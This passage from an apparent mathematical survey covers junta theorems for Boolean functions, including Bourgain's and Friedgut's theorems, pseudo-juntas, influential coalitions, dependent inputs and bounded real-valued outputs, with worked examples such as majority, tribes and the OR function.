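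One such step gives the coordinates a correlation of cos(90°/ℓ), which corresponds to flipping bits with probability δ ≈ (π/(4ℓ))². The chance of crossing is therefore at least about (2/π)·√δ. A half-space whose boundary passes through the origin attains the bound exactly. The same subadditivity of rotations also gives a lower bound of order 1/√k on the tail in Gaussian space. The **invariance principle** extends this lower bound to bits. Under this principle, a function behaves almost the same on bits as on Gaussian variables if no single variable has much influence after some noise.

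### Majority just misses the condition

For a majority vote among very many people, the noise sensitivity at rate δ is arccos(1 − 2δ)/π, or about 0.64√δ for small δ. This is the Gaussian half-space's value. Expressed through Fourier weights, the same formula becomes

Σ ρ^|S| f̂(S)² = (2/π)·arcsin ρ,

where ρ now denotes the correlation 1 − 2δ. The power series of the arcsine gives the weight for each size of set. Single variables have weight 2/π, or 63.7%, triples have 10.6% and sets of five have 4.8%. For large odd j, sets of j variables have weight about 0.51·j^(−3/2), and adding these up gives

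Fourier tail beyond k ≈ 0.51/√k.

Majority thus has a tail of the order at which Bourgain's theorem stops applying. At k = 100 the tail is about 5%, no matter how many people vote. But if only a fixed number of ballots are known, the error of the best guess at the outcome tends to 50% as the electorate grows. So no theorem of this kind can hold with an exponent smaller than 1/2, or with 0.52/√k as the threshold.

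In the proof above, majority falls on the border between the two cases of step 5. J is empty when there are enough voters, and the sum B is about 0.51·√k.

For k = 1, precise bounds are now known for functions without a dominant variable. Let θ be the largest absolute value of a single-variable coefficient. The total weight on single variables was known to be at most 2/π + Cθ, and *A Sharp Small-Coefficient Variant of Khintchine's Inequality and the Sharp π/2 Theorem* (2026) improves this to 2/π + Cθ² when θ is small. A balanced function with small θ must therefore have a tail beyond 1 of at least about 36%. Majority shows that the quadratic term has the right order. With 101 voters, θ is 0.0796 and the weight on single variables is 0.6398, which exceeds 2/π by about θ²/2.

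Kindler and Safra interpret Bourgain's theorem as a limit on how reliable fair voting can be. If each ballot has a small chance of being miscounted, a voting rule that treats all voters alike cannot be much more reliable than majority, unless it nearly always gives the same result. Under a much more reliable rule, a limited number of voters decide almost every election.

### When the tail is almost zero

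Suppose f has no weight on products of more than k variables, so its degree is at most k. Noam Nisan and Mario Szegedy showed that f then depends on at most k·2^(k−1) variables. If f depends on a variable, the derivative in that variable's direction is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most k − 1, and such a polynomial is nonzero on at least a fraction 2^(−(k−1)) of inputs. Every relevant variable therefore has at least that much influence, and the bound follows because the total influence is at most k. *Three lectures on Fourier analysis and learning theory* (2024) cites later work that lowers the number of variables to O(2^k), and the address function attains this order.

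Kindler and Safra proved that functions with a very small tail are close to these exact cases. Dinur, Filmus and Harsha (2017), in *Low degree almost Boolean functions are sparse juntas*, state the theorem as follows. For every k there is a threshold such that, if the tail h beyond k is below it, some Boolean function g of degree at most k satisfies

E[(f − g)²] ≤ h·(1 + O(h^(1/4))),

with a constant in the O that depends on k. For ±1 outputs the left side is four times the fraction of inputs on which f and g disagree. The error is thus close to h/4, and no function of degree k can do better, because f − g has the same coefficients as f on every set of more than k variables.

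The function with the parity exception illustrates this at k = 1. Its tail beyond 1 is about 1/512, and x₁ differs from the function on one input in 2,048, about a quarter of the tail. Ehud Friedgut, Gil Kalai and Assaf Naor proved the case k = 1 earlier.

Bourgain's theorem needs a much weaker hypothesis than the Kindler–Safra theorem but gives a weaker conclusion. For fair bits, Kindler and Safra require the tail to be below 3^(−8k)/M, where M is an unspecified constant. At k = 2 this is less than one part in 43 million, even before dividing by M. Bourgain's threshold falls only like a power of k. But in the Kindler–Safra theorem the number of variables depends only on k, so lowering the error does not require more variables, as *AND Testing and Robust Judgement Aggregation* emphasises.

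Hatami's *A remark on Bourgain's distributional inequality on the Fourier spectrum* (2006) follows Bourgain's proof and obtains an error bound with a term of order (log k)·√h. For k = 2 and h = 10⁻¹², √h is a million times larger than h. Kindler and Safra's theorem gives a much better approximation once h is small enough for it to apply.

Kindler and Safra also have a theorem for larger tails. It assumes that the tail is below a constant times k^(−1−η), which is a stronger assumption than Bourgain's. When the bits are fair and the tail is at most h, their junta has O(k·2^k/h) variables.

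### Halfspaces

A halfspace is a linear threshold function. Since majority is a halfspace, one might expect halfspaces that are clearly more stable than majority to depend on few variables. This is true for halfspaces of exact degree k, which depend on at most 2k − 1 variables, according to *Improved Approximation of Linear Threshold Functions*. At degree 10 the limit is 19 variables, compared with 5,120 from Nisan and Szegedy's bound. The paper also raises the question of whether there is a version of Bourgain's theorem with a similarly small junta.

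Diakonikolas, Jaiswal and colleagues answered the question. If f is a halfspace, ε and δ are small enough, and

NS_δ(f) ≤ c·ε^((2−δ)/(1−δ))·√δ

for a certain constant c, then f is ε-close to a junta on O((1/δ²)·log(1/δ)·log(1/ε)) variables. For δ = 1% and ε = 10%, and ignoring constants, this is about 100,000 variables, while 2^(1/δ) is about 10³⁰. The price is a stricter hypothesis, since the noise sensitivity must be below about ε²√δ instead of ε√δ.

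Their proof sorts the weights from largest to smallest and uses the **critical index**, the first position where the weight is at most δ times the Euclidean norm of the weights from that position on.

- If the critical index is 1, no weight dominates, and the weighted sum is close to a Gaussian variable. The halfspace is then either nearly constant or about as sensitive to noise as majority.
- If the critical index is larger than the allowed number of variables, each weight up to that point removes at least a fraction δ² of the remaining squared length. The remainder shrinks exponentially, and the variables at the head of the list almost always settle the output.
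- If it lies in between, fix the variables before it. For most settings of these variables, the rest of the function may be nearly constant, and then the fixed variables form the junta. Otherwise, for at least a fraction ε of settings, the rest is a halfspace with no dominant weight and a genuinely uncertain output, which makes the noise sensitivity too high.

The authors think the extra factor of ε in the hypothesis, which comes from the in-between case, is probably unnecessary.

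### Bounding a smaller power of the sensitivity

We can also weaken Friedgut's assumption without using the Fourier tail. Let s(x) again be the number of variables whose flip would change f at x, so that I = E[s]. Eldan and colleagues replaced this average by the average of a smaller power of s. If p is between 1/2 and 1, but not equal to 1/2, and E[s^p] ≤ A, then f is ε-close to a junta on at most

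2^(C·(A/ε)^(1/p))

variables, where C depends only on how far p is above 1/2. The case p = 1 is Friedgut's theorem.

A smaller power gives less weight to rare inputs with very high sensitivity. For x₁ with the parity exception, E[s] is 978 but E[s^0.6] is about 4.9. But such inputs can still make E[s^0.6] large. If the parity has a trillion variables instead of a million, E[s^0.6] rises to about 15,000, although the probability that s exceeds 11 is still 1/1024.

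The tribes function shows that the exponent 1/p in the junta's size is correct. With groups of w variables, s is typically of order w, so A is of order w^p. An approximation needs a fixed fraction of the roughly w·2^w variables, so the junta's size is exponential in w, which is of order A^(1/p). If tribes is used only on a subcube that covers a fraction μ of inputs, A falls to about μ·w^p. With ε proportional to μ, w is then of order (A/ε)^(1/p), as in the theorem.

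Majority is a counterexample to the theorem at p = 1/2. For majority, s is about n/2 when the margin is one vote, and s is zero otherwise. A one-vote margin has probability about 1.6/√n, so E[s^p] is of order n^(p−1/2), which stays bounded only if p is at most 1/2.

| Voters | E[s^0.5] | E[s^0.6] | E[s^0.75] | E[s] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1.13 | 1.67 | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| about a million | 1.13 | 4.2 | 30 | 798 |
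| about a trillion | 1.13 | 16.7 | 949 | 798,000 |

Even at p = 0.6, the moment grows slowly, only quadrupling when the number of voters is multiplied by a million. The constant C must therefore become very large as p approaches 1/2.

The boundary at p = 1/2 corresponds to the square root in Bourgain's theorem. Ivanisvili and Zhang's bound on how much variance noise removes, which they used for the Eldan–Gross inequality, translates into

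NS_δ(f) ≤ √(πδ/2)·E[√s].

A bounded average of √s thus guarantees noise sensitivity of at most order √δ at every noise rate δ. Majority has noise sensitivity of this order, and Bourgain's theorem applies only when the noise sensitivity is slightly smaller.

### The theorems side by side

In the table, h is the Fourier tail beyond k, and c and C are constants that may depend on ε, η or p but not on n.

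| Theorem | Hypothesis | Conclusion | Extremal example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nisan–Szegedy | h = 0 | f depends on at most k·2^(k−1) variables | address function, for the exponential size |
| Kindler–Safra | h below a threshold exponentially small in k | error about h/4 from a Boolean function of degree k | x₁ with rare exceptions, for the error |
| Friedgut | total influence I | ε-close to a junta on 2^(O(I/ε)) variables | tribes on a subcube, for the size |
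| Eldan and colleagues | E[s^p] ≤ A with 1/2 < p ≤ 1 | ε-close to a junta on 2^(C(A/ε)^(1/p)) variables | tribes on a subcube, for the size; majority, for p > 1/2 |
| Bourgain | h < c·k^(−1/2−η) | ε-close to a junta on k·10^k variables | majority, for the exponent 1/2 |
| Kindler, Kirshner and O'Donnell | h < c·k^(−1/2) | ε-close to a junta of size independent of n | majority, for the order of the threshold |
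| Diakonikolas, Jaiswal and colleagues | halfspace with NS_δ ≤ c·ε^((2−δ)/(1−δ))·√δ | ε-close to a junta on O((1/δ²)·log(1/δ)·log(1/ε)) variables | majority, for the factor √δ |

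## Does the conclusion survive when inputs are biased, continuous or dependent?

The theorems so far assume that the inputs are independent fair bits. If each variable is rarely on, like most features of a network, a function can have total influence below 1 and still depend on most of its variables.

### Rarely active inputs

In the **p-biased distribution**, each variable is independently on with probability p. When p is small, flipping a variable usually turns it on and produces a much less likely input. Most authors therefore use the **resampling influence** of xᵢ, which is the probability that redrawing xᵢ from its own distribution changes the output. Redrawing changes the value of xᵢ with probability 2p(1 − p), so the resampling influence is 2p(1 − p) times the flipping influence. For fair bits, it is half of Inf_i. Let I_p be the sum of the resampling influences.

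*A Structure Theorem for Boolean Functions with Small Total Influences* (Hatami, 2010) considers the OR of n variables at p = 1/n. When n = 1,000, one variable is on on average, and the probability that none is on is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 36.8%. Flipping a variable changes the output only when the other 999 are off, so the 1,000 flipping influences add up to about 368. But I_p is only 2 · 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.74.

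A bound on the sum of the flipping influences would not give a useful theorem here. If the sum is at most 10 at p = 1/1000, the rarer output has probability at most about 1%, so the function is nearly constant.

Suppose we see only the variables in a set J. If any of them is on, the output is on. If all of them are off, the output depends on the remaining variables. If J contains less than about 31% of the variables, "on" is the best guess in both cases, so seeing J does not improve our guess.

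| Share of variables in J | Error of the best guess |
|---|---|
| 0% | 36.8% |
| 30% | 36.8% |
| 50% | 23.9% |
| 76% | 10.0% |
| 90% | 3.9% |

These errors hardly change as n grows, so no junta of bounded size is close to the OR.

When each bit is 1 with small probability p, the proof of Friedgut's theorem fails at the hypercontractive step. With fair bits, a function that is nonzero on few inputs must have most of its Fourier weight on products of many variables. With small p, the event x₁ = 1 is also rare, but it involves only one variable. Keevash, Lifshitz and colleagues (2019) point out in *Hypercontractivity for global functions and sharp thresholds* that for this kind of reason, no sufficiently strong hypercontractive inequality holds for all functions when p is small.

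If p stays fixed as n grows, Friedgut's theorem still holds, with constants that depend on p. For monotone functions, *On The Influences of Variables on Boolean Functions in Product Spaces* (2009) bounds the size of the junta by exp(c·H(p)·B/ε), where c is a constant, B bounds the sum of the flipping influences and H(p) = p·ln(1/p) + (1 − p)·ln(1/(1 − p)). For the OR at p = 1/n, H(p)·B is about (ln n + 1)/e, so the bound grows like a power of n.

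### Short certificates instead of a short list

The OR depends on all its variables, but one variable being on is enough to guarantee that the output is on. A **certificate** is a set of variables such that the output is on whenever all of them are on, regardless of the other variables.

Random graphs provide similar examples. Let the variables be the possible edges of a graph on v vertices, each present with probability p = c/v, and let f be on if the graph contains a triangle. The number of triangles is roughly Poisson with mean λ = c³/6, so f is on with probability about 1 − e^(−λ). A triangle can appear anywhere, so no short list of edges is enough to predict f well, but when there is a triangle, its three edges are enough to prove that f is on.

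For a monotone f, Margulis and Russo showed that I_p equals 2(1 − p) times the rate at which the probability of "on" grows with ln p. For triangles λ is proportional to p³, so this rate is 3λe^(−λ), which never exceeds 1.11. I_p therefore stays below 2.22 for every number of vertices. The probability of a triangle rises slowly, since p must grow by a factor of about 2.8 to raise it from 10% to 90%.

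In 1999, Friedgut proved that graph properties with bounded I_p are close to properties with certificates of bounded size. The proof relies on the symmetry of graph properties, but he conjectured that the result holds for all monotone functions.

In an appendix to the same paper, Bourgain proved a weaker result without assuming symmetry. Suppose a monotone f is on with probability α, and p tends to 0 as n grows, at a rate that depends on I_p. Then turning on all the variables in some set of size at most C·I_p raises the probability that f is on to at least α + δ, where C and δ > 0 depend only on α. These variables have a noticeable joint effect, but the theorem does not give an approximation to f. Keevash and colleagues strengthened Bourgain's theorem and proved a hypercontractive inequality that works for small p, provided that fixing a few variables hardly affects the function.

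### Pseudo-juntas

Hatami described all Boolean functions with small total influence, monotone or not. Each set S of variables has a rule that makes S active or inactive depending only on the values of the variables in S. For a given input, the consulted variables are those in at least one active set. A **k-pseudo-junta** is a Boolean function whose output depends only on which variables are consulted and on their values, with at most k variables consulted on average.

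- An ordinary k-junta is a k-pseudo-junta in which one fixed set is always active.
- For the OR at p = 1/n, let each single variable form an active set when it is on. The average number of consulted variables is 1.
- For triangles, let the three edges of each possible triangle form an active set when all of them are present. The average number of consulted edges is at most 3λ. Consulting every edge in the graph would not work, because there are about cv/2 of them.
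- The address function with 20 address bits is a 21-pseudo-junta, although no small junta is close to it.

Every k-pseudo-junta has I_p at most 2k. If redrawing xⱼ changes the output, then xⱼ must be consulted either before or after the redraw. These two events are equally likely, and the probability of each, summed over all j, is at most k.

Hatami's theorem is an approximate converse. Under the p-biased distribution, every Boolean function is ε-close to a pseudo-junta with k at most exp(10¹⁰·⌈I_p⌉²/ε²), where ⌈I_p⌉ is I_p rounded up. The bound does not depend on n or p. For other product distributions, the squares become cubes and the constant becomes 10¹⁵. For the OR with ε = 0.1, the theorem allows an average of e^(10¹²) consulted variables, although an average of one is enough.

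Hatami also improved Bourgain's result for monotone f and p at most 1/2. For any fixed α and ε, turning on a bounded number of variables can raise the probability that f is on from α to at least 1 − ε.

This fails without monotonicity. Let f be on when an even number of variables are on, again at p = 1/n. Its total resampling influence is just under 2. But if we fix a few variables at any values, each output still has probability at least about 43%, so f has no short certificates. It is still a 1-pseudo-junta, because we can consult exactly the variables that are on.

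### From a pseudo-junta to short certificates

A monotone DNF is an OR of ANDs without negations, and its width is the number of variables in its longest AND. Friedgut conjectured that a monotone function is close to a monotone DNF of bounded width if its probability of being 1 rises slowly as each input becomes more likely to be 1.

In *Bounded Relative Boundary Implies Narrow DNF Approximation*, Liu and Meng (2026) proved that if f is monotone, p is at most 1/2 and I_p is at most K, then f is ε-close to a monotone DNF of width at most exp(C(K + 1)²/ε²), where C is a constant.

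The proof starts from Hatami's pseudo-junta h. When p is at most 1/2, turning variables on can activate sets but never deactivate them, and each rule depends on only d = O((K + 1)/ε) variables. But h may not be monotone, so an output of "on" may have no certificate.

**Making h monotone.** Take a variable xᵢ and fix all the others. Monotonicity fails only if h is on when xᵢ is off and off when xᵢ is on. We can repair this by making both outputs on or both off. Liu and Meng choose between these repairs at random, once for each variable, making both outputs on with probability 1 − p and both off with probability p. The table gives the chance that h disagrees with f on such a pair.

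| f when xᵢ is off, on | Error before the repair | Average error after it |
|---|---|---|
| off, off | 1 − p | 1 − p |
| off, on | 1 | (1 − p)² + p² |
| on, on | p | p |

The average error never increases. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol suggested the random choice, and GPT-6 Astra helped formalise the whole proof in the proof checker Lean.

We want the repairs to consult few variables. To apply a "both on" repair when xᵢ is on, we need to know what h would be with xᵢ off. Turning xᵢ off activates no new sets, so the variables we have already consulted are enough. A "both off" repair is harder because, when xᵢ is off, we need to know what h would be with xᵢ on, and turning it on may activate sets that contain variables we have not consulted.

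Liu and Meng therefore consult more variables. Let D be the set of variables that receive "both off" repairs. A set now counts as active if it would be active with every variable in D turned on. Each variable is in D with probability p, so this effectively raises the bias from p to 2p − p², which is less than 2p. If the rule for activating a set depends on d variables, the set is now active at most 2^d times as often as before. So the average number of consulted variables has a bound independent of n, and some choice of repairs keeps both this number and the error small.

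Suppose the repaired function u is on at some input, and we turn off every variable that we do not consult. The active sets stay active because their variables keep their values, and turning variables off activates no other sets. We therefore consult the same variables and find the same values, so u is still on. Since u is monotone, the consulted variables that are on form a certificate.

The DNF is the OR of all such certificates with at most w variables. It differs from u only on inputs where more than w of the consulted variables are on. By Markov's inequality, the probability of such an input is at most the average number of consulted variables divided by w.

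The theorem does not bound the number of ANDs, and the OR at p = 1/n needs a number of ANDs proportional to n. Liu and Meng leave open how many are necessary in general, how hard they are to find and what the best width is.

The width bound also depends on using the right measure of influence when p is close to 1. At p = 1 − 1/n, the AND of n variables has I_p close to 2/e, but no OR of short ANDs approximates it, because such an OR is either always 0 or almost always 1. This AND is not a counterexample to Friedgut's conjecture, which assumes a bound on p times the sum of the flipping influences. That quantity is about n/e here.

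If f is nearly a polynomial of degree d, we can reduce the p-biased case to fair bits. We can draw a p-biased input by choosing a random set that contains each variable with probability 2p, tossing fair coins for the variables in it and setting the rest to 0. Once the set is fixed, f is a function of fair bits, and a generalised Kindler–Safra theorem gives a junta. *Sparse juntas on the biased hypercube* (2017) combines the juntas for different sets into a single degree-d polynomial that approximates f.

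### Influential coalitions on continuous inputs

Let f be a balanced monotone function of n fair bits, one per voter, with outputs 0 and 1. The KKL theorem implies that, for any fixed ε, some coalition of O(n/log n) voters can force the output 1 with probability 1 − ε. Fixing the most influential variable at 1 raises the average of f by half that variable's influence, which is at least a constant times (log n)/n by the theorem. Repeating this step builds the coalition. The same argument works for the output 0.

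In 1992, Bourgain, Kahn, Kalai, Katznelson and Linial extended the KKL theorem to inputs drawn uniformly from [0,1]. In this setting, a variable's influence is the probability that its value can still change the output once the others are known. They also stated the corollary about coalitions, but an example in the same paper refutes it.

Let f be 1 if every xᵢ is at least 1/n, and 0 otherwise. This is the OR example with the outputs reversed and "xᵢ is below 1/n" as the rare event. Each variable has influence (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), or about 37%. Any single variable can force the output to 0, but setting a tenth of the variables to 1 raises the probability of output 1 only from 37% to 41%. Raising it to 90% requires setting about 89% of the variables to 1.

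Friedgut (2026), in *Small Influential Coalitions in [0,1]^n via the Junta Theorem*, recalls finding the mistake as a first-year graduate student, the evening before presenting the paper at a seminar. Friedgut later conjectured that a small coalition can always force at least one of the two outputs.

Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani (2026), in *A Resolution of Friedgut's Conjecture on Influential Coalitions*, proved this with coalitions of O(n/√(log n)) variables. The inputs can come from [0,1] or any finite set.

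For a monotone f, their proof fixes variables at their lowest value one at a time, as long as each step lowers the average of f by at least c·√(log n)/n. This takes at most n/(c·√(log n)) steps. If the average falls to ε, the fixed variables are a coalition that forces 0. Otherwise the process stops when every remaining variable has little influence towards 0, and these influences add up to at most c·√(log n).

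It remains to show that a function with total influence τ towards 0 has a coalition of exp(O(τ²)) variables that can force the output to be 1. With a small enough c, this coalition has at most √n members. To find it, Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani encode each input by many bits that are rarely on. Each bit carries a value, and the input equals the largest value among the bits that are on. The input is therefore at least t exactly when the OR of the bits with values at least t is on. The total resampling influence of an OR is at most twice the probability that it is on, however many bits it has. The encoded function therefore has small total influence, and Hatami's theorem for monotone functions gives the coalition.

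### Friedgut's shorter proof

Friedgut asked ChatGPT-6 Astra whether the junta theorem could replace Hatami's theorem in this proof, and later suggested an older method of turning continuous inputs into bits. The model found a shorter proof with a better bound, O(n/(ε·log n)).

Let K be the sum of the influences on [0,1]ⁿ. If we write each input in binary, the digits have total influence at most about 2K, because influence halves with each successive digit. The junta theorem then approximates f by a function of exp(O(K/η)) digits, where η is the allowed error. For some values of the variables that contain these digits, f equals one output b with probability at least 1 − η. Moving those variables to the endpoint b cannot lower this probability, so they form a coalition that forces b with probability at least 1 − η.

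But K may be large (about n/e in the example above), so the proof changes the distribution. Each variable remains uniform with probability 1 − ρ, is 1 with probability t, and is 0 with probability ρ − t. As t rises from 0 to ρ, the average of f rises by at most 1, and its rate of increase equals the total influence under the new distribution, so the total influence is at most 1/ρ for some t. The junta theorem then gives a set S of exp(O(1/(ρε))) variables that can force some output b.

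To return to uniform inputs, we add to the coalition a random set R that contains each variable outside S with probability ρ. These variables correspond to the ones that the changed distribution places at an endpoint, except that all of them are set to b, which can only help the coalition. With ρ of order 1/(ε·log n), S has at most √n members and R has O(n/(ε·log n)).

The bound is close to the best possible. Ajtai and Linial showed in 1993 that some nearly balanced functions of fair bits resist every coalition of up to cn/(log n)² variables, for a constant c > 0.

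Dinur and Friedgut proved the junta theorem on [0,1]ⁿ for monotone functions and conjectured it for all functions. Hatami disproved the conjecture in *Decision trees and influences of variables over product probability spaces*, using decision trees of constant depth. A version of the address function is also a counterexample. Its 20 address bits are the first 20 binary digits of a single continuous input. This input has influence at most 1, and the data bits contribute 1 in total, so the total influence is at most 2. But an approximation with 10% error needs 838,861 data bits, and longer addresses raise this number without limit while the total influence stays at most 2.

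Hatami proved that some decision tree of depth e^(O(I/ε²)) always approximates the function, where I is the total influence. The tree reads a bounded number of variables on each input, but which variables it reads can depend on the input.

### When inputs depend on one another

Let x₁ be a fair ±1 bit, let x₂ always equal x₁, and let f = x₁. If we redraw x₁ given x₂, it cannot change, and the same is true of x₂ given x₁. Both resampling influences are therefore zero, although f is equally likely to be +1 or −1.

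If x₁ and x₂ are always equal, flipping x₁ alone produces an input that never occurs. The functions x₁ and x₂ agree on every input that does occur, but when influence is defined by flipping, all of it belongs to x₁ for the first function and to x₂ for the second. Influences defined this way can also all be zero when the output depends on the input. For example, if three bits are always equal, flipping one never changes their majority, so every influence is zero even though the majority takes each value with probability 1/2.

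A resampling test avoids this problem if we redraw all the variables outside J together, given the values in J. Under any distribution, the probability that this redraw changes the output is between one and two times the error rate of the best guess from J. We need independence only to bound that probability by a sum of individual influences.

Individual influences can mislead even when no input is an exact copy of another. The following example resembles one in *Influence and sharp-threshold theorems for monotonic measures* (Graham and Grimmett, 2005). A coin is equally likely to have a 1/3 or a 2/3 chance of landing "yes", and 101 people each toss it once to decide their vote. The majority wins, so each side wins half the time. One vote changes the result only if the other hundred split evenly, which has probability about 0.02%. The flipping influences therefore add up to about 0.02, whereas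 a balanced function of independent fair bits has total influence at least 1.

The result is nevertheless close to a junta. The majority of any 25 votes predicts it with an error of about 4%, because those votes usually reveal which way the coin is biased. Since every set of 25 votes works equally well, the influences do not identify a particular set.

Graham and Grimmett instead use the **conditional influence** of a variable, the probability of the event when the variable is on minus its probability when the variable is off. In the voting example this is about 1/3 for every voter. They proved a KKL theorem for the conditional influences of monotone events. It assumes that every input has positive probability and that learning some variables are on never makes another variable less likely to be on. To prove it, they generate the dependent bits one at a time from independent uniform numbers,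 then apply the 1992 theorem for continuous inputs. But a variable can have a large conditional influence even if f does not depend on it, because it may only be correlated with a variable that f does depend on.

*Influences in Mixing Measures* (Koehler, Lifshitz and colleagues, 2023) proves versions of the KKL and Talagrand theorems for dependent inputs, where a variable's influence is the effect of changing it while the others stay fixed. The proofs assume that changing one variable multiplies or divides an input's probability by at most a constant factor, which rules out variables that are exact copies of each other. Each variable may interact directly with only a bounded number of others, and the distribution must satisfy a log-Sobolev inequality. The constant in the KKL theorem depends on all these bounds.

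They use the Ising model of a magnet to show why an assumption like this is necessary. Each point of a grid has a spin of +1 or −1, and neighbouring spins tend to agree. At high temperature, distant spins are nearly independent and the theorem applies. At low temperature, most spins agree, much like votes cast with a shared biased coin. On a d-dimensional grid of side L, each spin's influence on the majority is then exponentially small in L^(d−1).

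Setting a small fraction of the spins to +1 has almost no effect on the majority if the others stay as they are. But if we observe that a modest number of randomly chosen spins are all +1, the majority is almost certainly +1 too.

### Inputs with a fixed number of ones

The results of Graham and Grimmett and of Koehler and colleagues guarantee an influential variable but not a junta. A full junta theorem holds for one natural dependent distribution, in which exactly k of the n variables are on and all such inputs are equally likely. These inputs form a **slice** of the cube.

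A slice is the set of n-bit inputs with exactly k ones. Flipping one variable takes an input out of the slice, so influence is defined by swapping the values of two variables instead. The total influence I is the sum, over all pairs of variables, of the probability that a swap changes the output, divided by 2n. Karl Wimmer proved the junta theorem for slices, and *Orthogonal basis for functions over a slice of the Boolean hypercube* (Filmus, 2014) gives a simpler version of the proof. If p = k/n is at most 1/2, every Boolean function on the slice is ε-close to one that depends on at most O(p^(−O(I/ε))) variables. For p = 1/2, this has the same form as Friedgut's bound.

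The proof also follows Friedgut's, using Lee and Yau's hypercontractive inequality for random swaps. This inequality weakens as p falls, which is why 1/p appears in the bound.

When variables are rarely on, a function with low total influence can again depend on many of them. Suppose exactly one variable is on, and f indicates whether it is in the first half of the list. Swapping the values of two variables changes f only if they are in different halves and one of them is on, so the total influence is 1/4. But approximating f with 10% error requires reading 40% of the variables.

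*Harmonicity and invariance on slices of the Boolean cube* (2015) shows that a function has nearly the same average on a slice as on the p-biased cube if its total influence on the cube is far below √(p(1 − p)n). This bound is of the right order, because majority has total influence of order √n and takes both values equally often on the unbiased cube, but is constant on any slice.

*Boolean constant degree functions on the slice are juntas* (2018) proves that a function of exact degree d on the slice is exactly a junta. On the slice where half the variables equal 1, *A Near-Optimal Polynomial Distance Lemma Over Boolean Slices* (2025) lowers the number of variables in the junta to O(d·2^d), the same order as Nisan and Szegedy's bound for independent fair bits.

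## Does the conclusion survive when the output is a number?

A neural network usually returns a score or a probability, which becomes a yes/no answer only when someone applies a threshold. In this section f can take any value between −1 and 1. The Fourier expansion and Parseval's identity still hold, and the weights now add up to E[f²], which is at most 1. The error of an approximation g is the mean squared error E[(f − g)²]. When f and g both take only the values ±1, this is four times the fraction of inputs on which they disagree.

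### Two kinds of influence

Let D_i f again be half the difference between the values of f at xᵢ = 1 and at xᵢ = −1. The **L2 influence** of xᵢ is E[(D_i f)²], and the **L1 influence** is E|D_i f|. If f takes only the values ±1, then D_i f is always −1, 0 or 1, and both influences equal Inf_i. For other bounded functions, the L2 influence can be much smaller than the L1 influence. The L1 influence always lies between the L2 influence and the square root of the L2 influence.

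The proof of Friedgut's theorem relies on the two being equal. For any real-valued f, the hypercontractive inequality gives

Σ 3^(−(|S|−1)) f̂(S)² ≤ (E|D_i f|^(4/3))^(3/2), summed over the sets S that contain i.

Without the damping, the left side would be the L2 influence of xᵢ. For ±1 outputs, every power of |D_i f| has the same average, so the right side is Inf_i^(3/2), which is much less than Inf_i when Inf_i is small. But if every flip of xᵢ changes f by the same small amount, so that |D_i f| is always a, the right side is a², which is the L2 influence. We can then no longer use the inequality to learn where the weight lies.

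The proof works again if we use L1 influences throughout. Since |D_i f| is at most 1, the right side is at most the L1 influence to the power 3/2. The rest of the argument holds with the total L1 influence I₁ in place of I, and gives a set of at most I₁³·9^(I₁/ε)/(9ε²) variables that determines f up to a mean squared error of 2ε. Kelman and colleagues prove a bound of the same form by random restriction, along with a KKL theorem for L1 influences.

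The total L1 influence of a score f is also the average total influence of the yes/no decisions f_t, where f_t is "yes" when f(x) > t and the threshold t is chosen at random between −1 and 1. For example, a flip of variable i that moves f from 0.2 to 0.3 changes the decision with probability 0.05, which is |D_i f|.

### Majority averaged over noise

A bounded function can have small total L2 influence without being close to a junta. Dinur and colleagues give an example based on majority. Suppose a faulty machine misreads each ballot with probability 1/4, and let f(x) be the average result when the true ballots are x, counting a win for one candidate as +1 and a win for the other as −1. If the +1 candidate leads by 1,000 votes among a million voters, the machine declares that candidate the winner about 72% of the time, so f(x) is about 0.44, and changing a single ballot hardly affects it.

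Averaging over the noise multiplies the coefficient on each set S by 2^(−|S|), so it multiplies the weight on S by 4^(−|S|). We can then use the arcsine formula for majority's weights to calculate the following values for a million voters.

| | Majority | Noise-averaged majority |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 1 | 0.161 |
| Total L2 influence | 798 | 0.164 |
| Total L1 influence | 798 | 399 |
| Fourier tail beyond 10 | 0.16 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁹ |

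The variance, the total L2 influence and the tail hardly change if we add more voters, but the total L1 influence grows like 0.4√n.

Nearly all the weight lies on single variables, but it is spread evenly over all of them. If we know any fixed number of ballots in a large election, the mean squared error of our best guess is close to 0.161, the error from always guessing 0. Knowing half the ballots lowers it only to 0.081.

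So the analogue of Friedgut's theorem for L2 influence is false. The L1 version is true but useless here, because it allows a junta whose size grows exponentially in √n.

Applying a threshold at 0 turns the noise-averaged function back into majority and raises the total influence from 0.164 to 798. The mean-square change in a score can therefore be a very misleading guide to how often the decision changes.

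### How small must the tail be?

Bourgain's theorem requires a tail slightly below 1/√k, a condition that majority narrowly fails. Bounded functions need a much stricter condition, because noise-averaged majority has a tail that falls exponentially in k and is still far from every small junta. Some bound on the output is also necessary. The function (x₁ + … + xₙ)/√n, which takes values up to √n, has variance 1 and no weight beyond single variables, yet it is far from every small junta.

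For bounded functions, Dinur and colleagues proved that if k is at least 2 and

Fourier tail beyond k ≤ exp(−C·k²·log k/ε)

for a certain constant C, then some function of at most 2^(O(k))/ε² variables approximates f with mean squared error at most ε.

The proof uses the polynomial g formed by the terms of f's Fourier expansion that involve at most k variables. J is the set of variables whose L2 influence on g is at least about ε²·B^(−k), for a suitable constant B. The influences on g add up to at most k, so J has at most 2^(O(k))/ε² members. Dinur and colleagues show that if the variables outside J carried substantial weight, |g| would exceed 2 with probability at least exp(−O(k²·log k)/ε). But |f| never exceeds 1, so f and g would differ by at least 1 on all those inputs. The tail, which is the average of (f − g)², would then be larger than the theorem allows.

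We still need to explain why a polynomial with many small influences must sometimes be large. A sum of many small independent terms with total variance 1 behaves like a Gaussian variable and exceeds t with probability at least e^(−Kt²) for some constant K. The linear part of g is such a sum after a random restriction moves enough weight onto single variables. However, the higher-degree terms of g might cancel the linear part exactly where it is large.

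To get around this, take an input x where the linear part of g is large, and average g over noisy copies of x in which each bit has correlation ρ with the original bit. This average is a polynomial in ρ of degree at most k, and its linear coefficient is the linear part of g at x. A polynomial of degree k with linear coefficient a must reach a size of about |a|/k somewhere between ρ = −1 and ρ = 1, so the cancellation fails for some ρ. A linear part of order k is therefore enough to make g exceed 2, and this occurs with probability e^(−O(k²)). The factor log k in the theorem comes from the random restriction.

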